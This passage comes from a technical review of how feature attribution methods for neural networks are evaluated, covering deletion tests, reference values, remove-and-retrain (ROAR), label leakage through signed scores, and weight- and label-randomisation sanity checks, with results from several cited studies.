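A random ranking changes only the order in which features are removed, so any drop in output that depends only on how many are removed affects the method's curve and the random curve equally. For example, if each greyed-out pixel lowers the output by a fixed amount regardless of its position, this effect cancels when one curve is subtracted from the other.

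The damage from removing pixels usually also depends on how they are arranged. Random pixels are scattered over the image, while the highest-scoring pixels of an attribution method often form blobs or follow outlines. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) found that smoother patterns of removal are less likely to change a network's decision. A deletion test therefore puts methods with smooth maps at a disadvantage, because removing scattered pixels does extra harm unrelated to their importance. When the tester removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, the bias reverses, and a smooth map may beat the random ranking without containing any information. Removing whole blocks, as Samek and colleagues did, makes the two kinds of damage more alike, but an attribution method can still choose adjacent blocks.

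In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) measured how far these shapes are from random scatter. They trained a network on only the masks, the black-and-white patterns that mark which pixels an attribution method ranks highest. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network classified almost 80% of images correctly using one method's masks, compared with 85% for a network given the full images. With masks of random pixels, accuracy would have been only 10%.

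A better control keeps the shape of the mask but removes its link to the image. Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, used the mask that the same attribution method produced for another, randomly chosen photograph. They also shifted this mask by 10 to 100 pixels in each direction, because the objects in the photographs tended to be in the centre and an unshifted mask would still have covered them.

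They used these borrowed masks to set an upper bound on the accuracy lost to damage alone. The bound starts from the accuracy lost when they removed the least important pixels first, which includes any loss from damage. They then used the borrowed masks to correct for the difference in shape between masks of important and unimportant pixels. With 20% of the pixels blurred, all four methods they tested still beat a random ranking after allowing for this bound. The calculation assumes that a mask does as much damage to another image as to its own, which is plausible on average but hard to check.

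### The reference value can pick the winner

In a linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing the value xᵢ with the reference value rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), so the correct order of removal depends on the reference value. For example, suppose one pixel has weight 10 and brightness 0.8, and another has weight 7 and brightness 1. Painting them black (0) lowers the output by 8 and 7, so the first pixel should be removed first. Painting them mid-grey (0.5) lowers it by 3 and 3.5, so the second pixel should be removed first. Integrated gradients gives the pixels exactly these scores, 8 and 7 with a black reference image and 3 and 3.5 with a grey one, so it ranks them correctly only when the test uses the same reference value.

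Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied this effect in theory and in practice in *Back to the Baseline*, where "baseline" means the reference value. They prove that filling with zeros makes integrated gradients and three other methods optimal for any linear model, because all four rank the pixels by wᵢxᵢ. If the tester instead adds random noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel, the output changes by wᵢ/2 on average, whatever the pixel's original value. This average depends only on the weight, which is what the plain gradient measures. They conclude that the plain gradient is optimal in this case. Their proof has a sign error, although the best ranking still changes with the reference value. Positive noise raises the output at pixels with positive weights, so the lowest deletion curve comes from taking the most negative weights first, the reverse of the gradient's order.

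In their experiments, they ran more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, using a standard network called ResNet50. They repeated the deletion test with 11 ways of replacing pixels, including zeros, the average colour of the dataset, a random colour, two kinds of noise, and shuffling the pixels within the image. The ranking of the methods changed so much from one replacement to the next that a researcher could choose a replacement to favour a particular method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* had found the same on a smaller scale. In its deletion test, the gradient multiplied by the input ranked first when removed pixels were replaced with the average colour, but SHAP ranked first when they were replaced with random colours.

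The insertion test gave much steadier rankings on ResNet50, but Picard and colleagues do not consider this an advantage. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unfamiliar images, because the test starts with an image that contains only the replacement. Most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled the training data. The insertion test may therefore give the best score to whichever method restores a normal-looking image soonest. Its rankings were less steady on a second network, a vision transformer. Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a solution, but this did not remove the dependence on the reference value.

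No reference value in the study was clearly the right one. Those that removed more information also produced stranger images, and the network confidently assigned a class to several of the "empty" images. Filling the gap with realistic content can hide a feature's importance. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, an image generator used to fill in the missing background will add more snow, and the background will wrongly appear not to matter. Picard and colleagues suggest computing a separate empty image for each network, one that brings the activations before the network's last layer close to zero. This balanced removing information and avoiding strange images better than the existing options did.

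Less conspicuous replacements make the tests more consistent. Rong and colleagues replaced each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the removal hard to spot. They ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 when they replaced pixels with the dataset's average colour and 0.58 when they used the neighbour average.

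### Guardrails from random features and shuffled labels

A tester can detect some bad replacements by drawing a few reference lines on the plot. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Sharpe and colleagues, 2022) used three in 1,350 experiments on five datasets of tabular data, such as credit records. The first line was the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, which give it nothing to learn. If a removal curve falls below this line, something other than lost information must be harming the model. The second line marked the highest rank that the attribution method gave to any of four columns of random numbers added to the data before training. Features below that rank are probably unimportant, so the shape of the curve beyond it matters little. The third line was the curve for a random order of removal.

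The worst replacement tested was the value farthest from the original one. It made the curves fall steeply, which could be mistaken for a sign of excellent attributions. But the curves often fell below the shuffled-label line while the method was still removing features that it ranked above the random columns. The area of this forbidden region was three times as large as with the median or a value drawn from the data. The lines can expose a gross failure of this kind, but a curve that stays within all of these limits may still fall partly because the inputs are unfamiliar to the model.

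### When the method and the test do the same thing

Some attribution methods are built from ablations. The simplest ablates one feature at a time, so it measures the same thing as the first step of a deletion test. If the model is additive and both use the same reference value, this method must produce the best possible deletion curve. Outperforming a random ranking then confirms that the researcher's code works, but it isn't independent evidence that the scores are right. As Edin and colleagues note, critics have argued that such tests are themselves attribution methods, and that a high score may only show that two methods are similar.

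A method can also optimise the score directly. Hase and colleagues allowed each method about 1,000 runs of the model per text. Their "random search" used these runs to try random sets of words and kept the set with the best score, which makes it a much stronger baseline than a single random ranking. Random search beat LIME, which fits a linear model to the outputs for partly masked inputs, in 9 of 10 comparisons on sufficiency. Only a more systematic search of their own design beat random search consistently, by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness.

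Hase and colleagues see nothing wrong with optimising these scores, provided that the model has learned to handle texts with missing words. That is reasonable if the explanation claims only that keeping or removing these words in this way has this effect on the output, since the scores measure that effect directly. A wider claim about what the model relies on needs evidence other than the score that guided the search. Testing with a different kind of replacement is a partial safeguard. Hameed and colleagues varied the reference values in the attribution method and in the test separately, so that a method could not outperform others merely because the two matched.

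## Removing features and retraining the model

One way to handle unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the network on images with the same kind of gaps. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test based on this idea, called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". In its best-known result, several popular attribution methods did worse than a random ranking. Later studies have traced much of that result to the test itself.

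### The procedure and the original results

The test has six steps:

1. Train a network on the original images and compute an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring share of the pixels with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture, starting from random weights, on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
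5. Train five such networks and average their accuracy, then do the same for other shares (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%).
6. Repeat everything with a random ranking and with an edge detector in place of the attribution method.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall further. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 rankings with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). Retraining greatly raised accuracy even when pixels were removed at random. With 90% of the pixels gone, the original ImageNet network classified 0.5% of the images correctly, while the retrained networks reached 63.5%, compared with 76.7% on intact images.

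The table shows the retrained networks' accuracy with 90% of the pixels removed. Guided backpropagation computes a modified gradient, discarding negative signals as they pass back through the network. SmoothGrad averages the maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
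|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad (of integrated gradients) | 69.8% | 82.9% | 64.5% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (of gradients) | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
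| VarGrad (of gradients) | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation performed worse than the random ranking at nearly every fraction of pixels removed. SmoothGrad did not improve their results, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad far outperformed the random ranking.

Concluding from this that gradients are uninformative requires four assumptions, each of which can be false: that no other feature can substitute for a removed one, that a low score means a feature is unimportant, that accuracy depends on which pixels are missing and not on the pattern of the gaps, and that the retrained network relies on the same features as the original.

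Doing much worse than a random ranking is also different from matching it. On Birdsnap, a model retrained on only the tenth of pixels that integrated gradients scored lowest reached 60% accuracy, compared with 38% for a random tenth. This gap shows that the ranking did contain some information, but put useful pixels at the bottom.

### Redundant features

Suppose a dataset has four features. A and B are both exact copies of the label, and C and D are noise. A trained model relies on A, has overfitted slightly to C and D, and does not use B. The correct ranking for this model is A, C, D, B. If a tester removes the top half and retrains, B always remains and the new model reaches 100% accuracy. A random ranking removes both copies from one example in six, which lowers accuracy to about 92%. Because the test favors rankings that lower accuracy more, the random ranking scores better than the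 correct one.

Hooker and colleagues knew of this problem. They recommended recomputing the attributions after each retraining for models that ignore some of their inputs, but considered this unnecessary for deep networks. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, found that recomputing matters for text. They masked the highest-scoring 10% of the words, retrained the network, computed new attributions and masked the next 10%. On hospital notes labelled for diabetes, which are long and repetitive, masking by gradient scores beat random masking only when the scores were recomputed.

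The study tested up to four attribution methods on eight datasets with two kinds of language model, and measured each method's advantage over random masking as a percentage of the largest possible advantage. On a dataset of sentence pairs, integrated gradients scored 57% with RoBERTa and −14% with an older type of network. If a method does worse than random masking with one model, that is therefore only weak evidence about how it will do with another.

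### Negative scores that leak the label

The sign of the scores causes a more damaging problem. For example, if the word "long" occurs in 60 of 100 negative film reviews and 50 of 100 positive ones, a model that used only this word would classify 110 of the 200 reviews correctly, or 55%.

Suppose that a trained model treats "long" as slight evidence for a negative review, and that the attributions correctly reflect this. The word gets a positive score in negative reviews, where it supports the model's answer, and a negative score in positive reviews, where it counts against the answer. When the tester removes the words with the highest scores, "long" disappears from the negative reviews but stays in the positive ones, so any review that still contains it is positive. A retrained model can label every review with "long" as positive and the rest as negative, which gets 150 of the 200 right,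 or 75%. Removing a correctly identified feature has made the task easier by leaking the label, which random removal would not have done.

Madsen and colleagues had already described such a leak. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify this leak as a main cause of ROAR's strange results. They call a feature secondary evidence for a class if it helps predict that class but is more useful for predicting another. Using a first-order approximation, they derive that removing the highest-scoring features first increases the information such a feature carries about the label. In their handwritten-digit examples, the pixels with negative scores in a picture of a 7 form a 1, and these pixels remain after 90% of the image is removed.

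A feature that supports the right class can still get a negative attribution. Classifiers usually convert raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If two classes start with equal raw scores and a feature adds 1 to the right class and 2 to the wrong one, the probability of the right class falls from 50% to 27%. The feature's attribution for that probability is then negative, although the feature raised the right class's raw score.

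An appendix to the original study gives good evidence that the signs of the scores mattered. Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking the pixels, which is the same as ranking them by magnitude. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation then all did slightly better than random. The headline result therefore applies to signed scores, which users ignore if they look only at how strongly each pixel is highlighted.

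Signs do not explain every failure. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) ranked pixels by the magnitude of the gradient. They trained one network on only the top-ranked pixels and another on the bottom-ranked ones, then subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A random ranking scores zero on average. Over four image datasets, the gradients of ordinary networks sometimes failed this test badly, while those of networks trained to resist adversarial attacks (tiny changes to an image that fool a classifier) passed it fairly consistently.

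### Keeping the important features instead

Cai and colleagues propose two ways around the sign problem. One is to remove pixels by the magnitude of their scores, which removes strong evidence regardless of the class it favours. In the review example, this would remove "long" from every review, so its removal would leak no information. In the paper's illustration, which uses a picture of a kite, accuracy was 6% lower after removal by magnitude than after random removal. The other way is to keep the highest-scoring pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy is better.

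They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning, which takes less compute because it only briefly continues the original network's training on altered images. The tester can fine-tune the whole network or only the classification head, the last layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. Tuning only the head, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, is about 100 times faster than retraining.

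The extended version of the paper, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), gives the accuracies for each variant. These are for CIFAR-10 with 90% of the pixels removed, where the network scored 94.4% on intact images:

| Test | Better result | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the highest scores and retrain (ROAR) | Lower | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
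| Keep the highest scores and retrain | Higher | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| Keep the highest scores and fine-tune the whole network | Higher | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| Keep the highest scores and fine-tune the head | Higher | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |
| Remove the largest magnitudes and fine-tune the head | Lower | 19.1% | 20.0% | 20.3% | 19.7% |

All three methods do worse than the random ranking under ROAR but better in every test that keeps the highest-scoring pixels. For plain gradients, retraining on only the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels gave 73% accuracy and retraining on the lowest-scoring tenth gave 74%, both well above the accuracy for a random tenth. This is the expected result if a gradient's magnitude matters but its sign does not.

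The extended version suggests comparing the two orders directly, since keeping a good method's top-ranked pixels should give higher accuracy than removing them. Integrated gradients met this standard on all three small datasets, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad met it only on handwritten digits.

There are reasons to doubt Cai and colleagues' conclusion that keeping features is the sounder test. The label still leaks, and the leak now makes the attribution method look better. If a tester keeps the highest-scoring words in the 200 reviews, "long" stays in 60 negative reviews and disappears from the positive ones, so a retrained model can reach 80% accuracy with a word that previously gave 55%. The positions of the gaps can also reveal the label. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right of an image, and a retrained classifier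 can infer the answer from the location of the masked pixels. This makes a good map look bad under ROAR, but in a keep test it would make any map that encodes the model's answer look good.

Cai and colleagues also expected, for theoretical reasons, that integrated gradients would perform best, and they count that result as support for their tests. This reasoning assumes part of the ranking that the tests are supposed to establish. Integrated gradients had a further advantage because its reference value was also used to replace the removed pixels.

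Hooker and colleagues had also tried keep-and-retrain, but dismissed it as a poor way to tell methods apart. Cai and colleagues reply that Hooker's comparison mixed signed scores with squared ones. In the original ImageNet results, SmoothGrad-Squared of gradients, the clear winner under remove-and-retrain, did no better than random under keep-and-retrain. Keeping the top tenth of features it selected gave 63.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for a random tenth and 70.4% for integrated gradients.

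The head-only tests also let Cai and colleagues compare methods on large pretrained networks. They measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the features with the highest scores and one for removing those with the largest score magnitudes. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.5 with ResNet-50 but only 3.3 with SwinT, a transformer, where it was hard to distinguish from random. A version averaged over noisy inputs scored 30 with both networks. One possible cause of the low score is cancellation. For f = (x₁ − x₂)², the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) keeps the two features equal, so the gradient is zero throughout and both features score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

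### Blurred maps get better scores

In a published review of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a NeurIPS reviewer warned that ROAR might favour coarse maps over fine-grained ones. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2026) shows that ROAR does favour coarse maps.

Their argument uses mutual information. I(U; V) is the average number of bits by which learning U reduces uncertainty about V. Let X be the image, A the attribution map and Z everything on the model's side that could affect the map, such as the trained weights and the choice of attribution method. Let Ã be a version of the map that someone computes from A alone, for instance by blurring it. The data processing inequality then guarantees that

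I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

For a given image, the blurred map cannot contain more information about the model than the original map. But ROAR depends on how much information about the label remains in the altered images, which the inequality does not limit.

Song and colleagues construct an extreme case with two coin flips as the features and the first flip as the label. An attribution map correctly shows which flip a model relies on, and the tester removes that flip and retrains. If the model relied on the second flip, the first stays in the data and the retrained model is always right. A map that always points to the first flip contains no information about the model, but removing that flip always removes the label, so retrained accuracy falls to 50%, the best possible ROAR score.

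A model that relies on an irrelevant coin is not very realistic, so they also ran experiments on CIFAR-10, house numbers and the CUB-200 collection of bird photographs. They applied two simple filters to nine kinds of map, including uninformative ones, and removed 10%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and a filter that replaces each score with the highest one nearby improved it in 74. Many of the differences were small, and the comparisons are not independent because they share datasets and networks. But across the unfiltered methods, the smoothness of the maps alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variance in retrained accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

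The inequality alone does not prove a bias, because a ranking can improve without gaining any information about the model. If a method ranks the pixels in exactly the wrong order, multiplying its scores by −1 produces the best ranking, and a good test should score it higher. Blurring might also improve a ranking by averaging out noise. Two baselines that contain no information about the model provide better evidence of a bias. On the bird photographs, removing half of the pixels at random left 71% accuracy, while removing a single random rectangle of the same area left 28%. With 90% of the pixels removed, the figures were 62% and 5%.

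This casts doubt on the methods that did best in the original study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. On Birdsnap, removing half of the pixels with either method (applied to gradients) left 33% accuracy, in the same range as the random rectangle on the other bird dataset. The datasets and training differ, so this does not show that the two methods are no better than a rectangle. The original study cannot show how much of their advantage came from the shape of the removed areas, because its random baseline removed only scattered pixels. Shape may also explain why SmoothGrad-Squared did so poorly when only its top-ranked tenth of the pixels was kept, since one compact patch may show less of a scene than the same number of scattered pixels.

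A lower ROAR curve is therefore good evidence for one method over another only if their maps are about equally smooth. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the maps' smoothness alongside the scores. Borrowed masks like those of Brocki and Chung would be a better safeguard. Researchers still use plain ROAR. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method has the lowest ROAR curve on CIFAR-10 and presents this as proof that the method finds the features essential to the model's decisions.

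### The original model or the data

That last claim would be hard to justify even with perfectly matched baselines, because ROAR tests a new network and never measures how the original model responds. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the two networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original too. Shah and colleagues justify retraining on the grounds that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. Madsen and colleagues concede that their version evaluates an architecture rather than a particular trained model.

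Another NeurIPS reviewer raised the case of a network that classifies handwritten digits using only decoy pixels in the corner. A faithful map highlights the corner. Once those pixels are removed, a new network can learn from the digit itself, so accuracy stays high and the faithful map gets a bad score. ROAR would therefore penalise the maps that people need to catch a model relying on the wrong features.

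The same confusion affects the experiment on artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate their test. All 16 features contain a shared source of noise, and only four also contain the signal that determines the label. They defined the worst possible ranking as the one that puts the other 12 features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these 12. With retraining, it held steady until they began removing the four informative features, which they took as a success for ROAR. But the 12 features are suppressors, which a fitted linear model will generally use to cancel the shared noise, so the early fall in accuracy reflected the model's actual use of them. A retrained model doesn't need them because it can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone.

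Retraining is therefore better for finding out which features carry information about the label than for auditing one particular model. Sarpong and Commey still rate ROAR among the more defensible tests of whether attributions are faithful to a model, because it controls for unfamiliar inputs. Fine-tuning only the head stays closer to the original model but controls less for unfamiliar inputs, since the frozen layers still process images unlike any they were trained on. That is probably why accuracy with random pixels fell to 19% on CIFAR-10, not far above the 10% expected from guessing, and why the test that removes the largest magnitudes could hardly distinguish the methods there.

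Retraining may be unnecessary if the removed pixels are replaced less conspicuously. When Rong and colleagues replaced them with the mean colour and removed the most important pixels first, the rankings of eight methods with and without retraining had a correlation of only 0.15. When they used a noisy average of the neighbouring pixels instead, the correlation rose to 0.84, and to 0.94 when they removed the least important pixels first. Skipping the retraining cut the computing time by more than 99% and meant that the original model was the one tested. The test still favoured smooth maps, and in Song and colleagues' experiments with it, blurring the maps improved the score in 78 of 81 comparisons.

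## Comparing trained networks with randomised ones

Removal tests change the image, whereas Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, changed the network. They computed an attribution map for a trained network, randomised its weights, and computed a second map for the same image. If the two maps look alike, neither can show what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues took the idea from randomisation tests in statistics, and many later comparisons between trained and random networks build on their paper.

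### How the two tests work

The first test randomises the weights. In a linear model, where the gradient map is the list of weights, new weights give a new map. In a deep network, the tester starts at the output layer, replaces its weights with random numbers and computes the map again. They then randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights are left. For Inception v3, a large network trained on ImageNet, this cascade took 17 steps. In another version, the tester randomises only one layer, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

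In the second test, the tester shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network of the same architecture until it gives more than 95% of these images their shuffled labels. It can only do so by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The tester then compares the new network's maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation is the same whether the network was trained on the random diagnoses or the true ones, it doesn't explain the relation between a scan and the correct diagnosis.

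They used four measures of similarity between maps:

- the rank correlation of the scores, with their signs
- the rank correlation of the scores' magnitudes, without signs
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the average level, the spread and the pattern of two maps, patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of gradients, which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map

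Comparing random noise with the maps that three gradient-based methods produced for 50 ImageNet photographs shows what low similarity looks like. All four similarity measures came out within 0.005 of zero. The test has no fixed pass mark. A method does well if its maps' similarity to those from the trained network falls quickly and far as the network loses its learned weights.

### Which methods passed

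Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed a great deal, so they passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map. Their maps hardly changed on any of the networks, however many layers were random. For example, when a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays was given completely random weights, its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from the trained network's map.

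For integrated gradients and the simpler gradient-times-input method, the rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks' signed attributions fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The correlation stayed well above zero when the signs were ignored, and a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the attribution map after several blocks of the network had been randomised.

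The bird remains visible because these methods multiply something that depends on the network by the image. For example, suppose two linear models have weights drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, and half the pixels in an image are black (0) and half are white (1). Both maps are zero at every black pixel. The correlation between the maps is 0 if they keep their signs, but 0.47 if we take absolute values. Comparing maps with pure noise can't show how much of their similarity comes from the image, because noise doesn't contain the image. For methods of this kind, a fairer baseline is the similarity between the maps of two random networks.

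The label test gave similar results. Gradient maps changed substantially and Grad-CAM maps became more fragmented. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit when the network had memorised random labels. The signs of the integrated gradients changed, but the digit's shape remained clear, and Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation.

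They concluded that the methods that failed the tests are unsuitable for tasks that depend on the model or the data, such as debugging. They acknowledged that a map that ignores the weights might still reflect the architecture. They presented the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

### The comparison with an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues compared attribution maps for Inception v3 with the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a network nor training data. The maps most similar to that output came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the methods that failed the weight test. The edges often fell on the object the network had predicted, so a viewer could easily mistake them for an explanation of the prediction.

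Even a random network can produce edges in a gradient map. Suppose a network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, sets negative responses to zero and adds up the rest. The filter covers each pixel at nine positions, and the pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at the positions where the response is positive. In a patch of plain sky, the response is positive at all nine positions or at none, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, the response is positive at some positions and not at others, so the gradient changes. This happens whatever the weights are, so edges in a map are not evidence that the network has learned anything.

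The calculation concerns plain gradients, which passed the test in deep networks, so it does not explain why guided backpropagation failed. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that a similar principle might apply to stacked layers. They also cite other researchers who found through theoretical analysis that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image.

### Whether the choice of task decides the result

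Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the maps for a trained network and a randomised one can agree even when the attribution method is not at fault. In a picture of a handwritten digit, a random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and the correct map for a trained network also highlights the digit. ImageNet photographs have a milder form of the same problem, because they often show one object in the centre.

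They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random network would not single out:

- In the first task, they deleted the bottom half of half the digit images and trained a network to detect the deletion. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network.
- In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The maps for each network highlighted the object that it had to name.
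- In the third, they placed two small photographs side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. After further training on this task, a network reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps gave positive scores only to the photograph that mattered, while the maps for a random network gave positive scores to both.

Yona and Greenfeld found that guided backpropagation passed on all three tasks, as did plain gradients where tested. They present example maps instead of similarity scores, and they cover only these two methods. But even a few examples can refute the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model, because a method that highlights the espresso and not the baboon must be using the learned weights.

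Yona and Greenfeld call the problem confounding, because the task affects both the network, through its training, and the choice of test images. That word seems too strong, because Adebayo and colleagues compared the trained and randomised networks on the same image, so a difference in images cannot explain their results. The new experiments show that the effect of training on the map varies from task to task. The original result still matters for someone who works with ordinary photographs, because a guided backpropagation map that outlines a bird would look much the same if the network had learned nothing about birds.

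Both sides accept that a useful attribution must depend on the model. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that this requirement, when tested on suitable tasks, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

### Noise gets the best score

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2023) starts from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do poorly in tests that randomise the network from the top. But when Binder and colleagues covered parts of ImageNet photographs with blurred patches, the same methods clearly outperformed gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on three networks.

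They traced part of the contradiction to the similarity measure. For two patches A and B with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_AB, the SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Suppose that the two means are equal, both variances are 1 and the constants are negligible. A covariance of 0.9 then gives an SSIM of 0.9, and a covariance of 0 gives an SSIM of 0. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with given means and no negative covariance, the expected SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero. A method that draws fresh random numbers for every map meets this condition, so it gets close to the best possible score without looking at the network at all.

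Gradients in deep networks vary erratically from pixel to pixel, much like noise, so part of the good score for gradient maps may come from noise that would differ between any two networks. Rank correlation has the same weakness, since two independent random maps have a rank correlation near zero.

Passing the test thus supports only the claim that the maps change when the weights change, but researchers sometimes claim more. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which describes an image classifier designed to be easy to interpret, reports that the cascading test found little similarity between the maps before and after randomisation. The paper presents this as a sign that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", but random maps would have produced the same low similarity.

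### What stays the same when the top layers are random

Binder and colleagues also object to the cascade itself. Halfway through, the network has trained lower layers φ and random upper layers g, so its output is g(φ(x)). If φ does not respond to a pixel, the output cannot depend on that pixel, whatever g is. A correct map must give the pixel a score of zero both before and after the randomisation, so some similarity between the two maps is a sign of accuracy.

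They demonstrated this with VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. They kept everything up to layer 12, randomised the later layers five times and computed maps by relevance propagation. Plain surfaces such as a lake and a lawn scored low in the original maps and in all the maps from the randomised networks. Channels that were strongly active at layer 12 also tended to keep contributing strongly to the output, because a random layer mixes its inputs without removing the large ones.

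Some architectures change even less when a layer is randomised. Residual networks have skip connections, which copy activations past each group of layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised a late layer of ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original scores, and the attribution map stayed largely the same. A correct map should change little in this case, because the network itself had changed little.

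These arguments explain why a good method may respond slowly at the start of the cascade. They don't fully account for guided backpropagation, whose maps in the original experiments barely changed even when every layer was random. Its success with blurred patches doesn't prove that its maps reflect the network, because a map that follows an object's outline could cover the object well without containing any information about the network. Binder also co-invented layer-wise relevance propagation, which looks much better in the patch test than in the randomisation test.

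### Two repairs

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, collected the objections and revised the test. They kept the signs of the scores. To put maps on a common scale, they endorsed dividing each map by the root of its average squared score. The original test used the highest and lowest scores, which a single extreme pixel can determine. They also randomised the network from the bottom up, or all at once, so that trained lower layers couldn't pass their structure upwards.

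Their smooth test averages each network's maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of each image, which removes much of the erratic variation, and then compares the trained network's average with the randomised network's. On ImageNet with VGG-16 and ResNet-18, gradient-based methods did worse under the smooth test, while guided backpropagation's results barely changed, as expected if noise had made the gradient-based methods look better than they were. But most of the difference between methods remained. The largest gap in SSIM between any two methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Averaging over noisy copies also turns a gradient map into a SmoothGrad map, so the score no longer describes the plain gradient map that a user would look at.

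Their second repair, the efficient test, abandons similarity and measures complexity. It sorts a map's scores into bins, as in a histogram, and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after the whole network has been randomised:

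(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

Suppose there are four bins, with 85% of the pixels in one and 5% in each of the others. The entropy is 0.59. If randomising the network spreads the pixels evenly, the entropy increases to 1.39, a relative rise of 1.36. A method that draws random numbers for every map scores close to zero, because its entropy is about the same before and after randomisation.

Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten attribution methods on two ImageNet networks and two small networks for digits and clothes. No method was best on all four. Even with the network fully randomised, no method's maps became as complex as random attributions, and the researchers concluded that all ten performed poorly in absolute terms. That conclusion holds only if a random network should have a random-looking map. But a random network still responds to the image in a definite way, and the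 edge calculation above shows that its correct gradient map can have visible structure.

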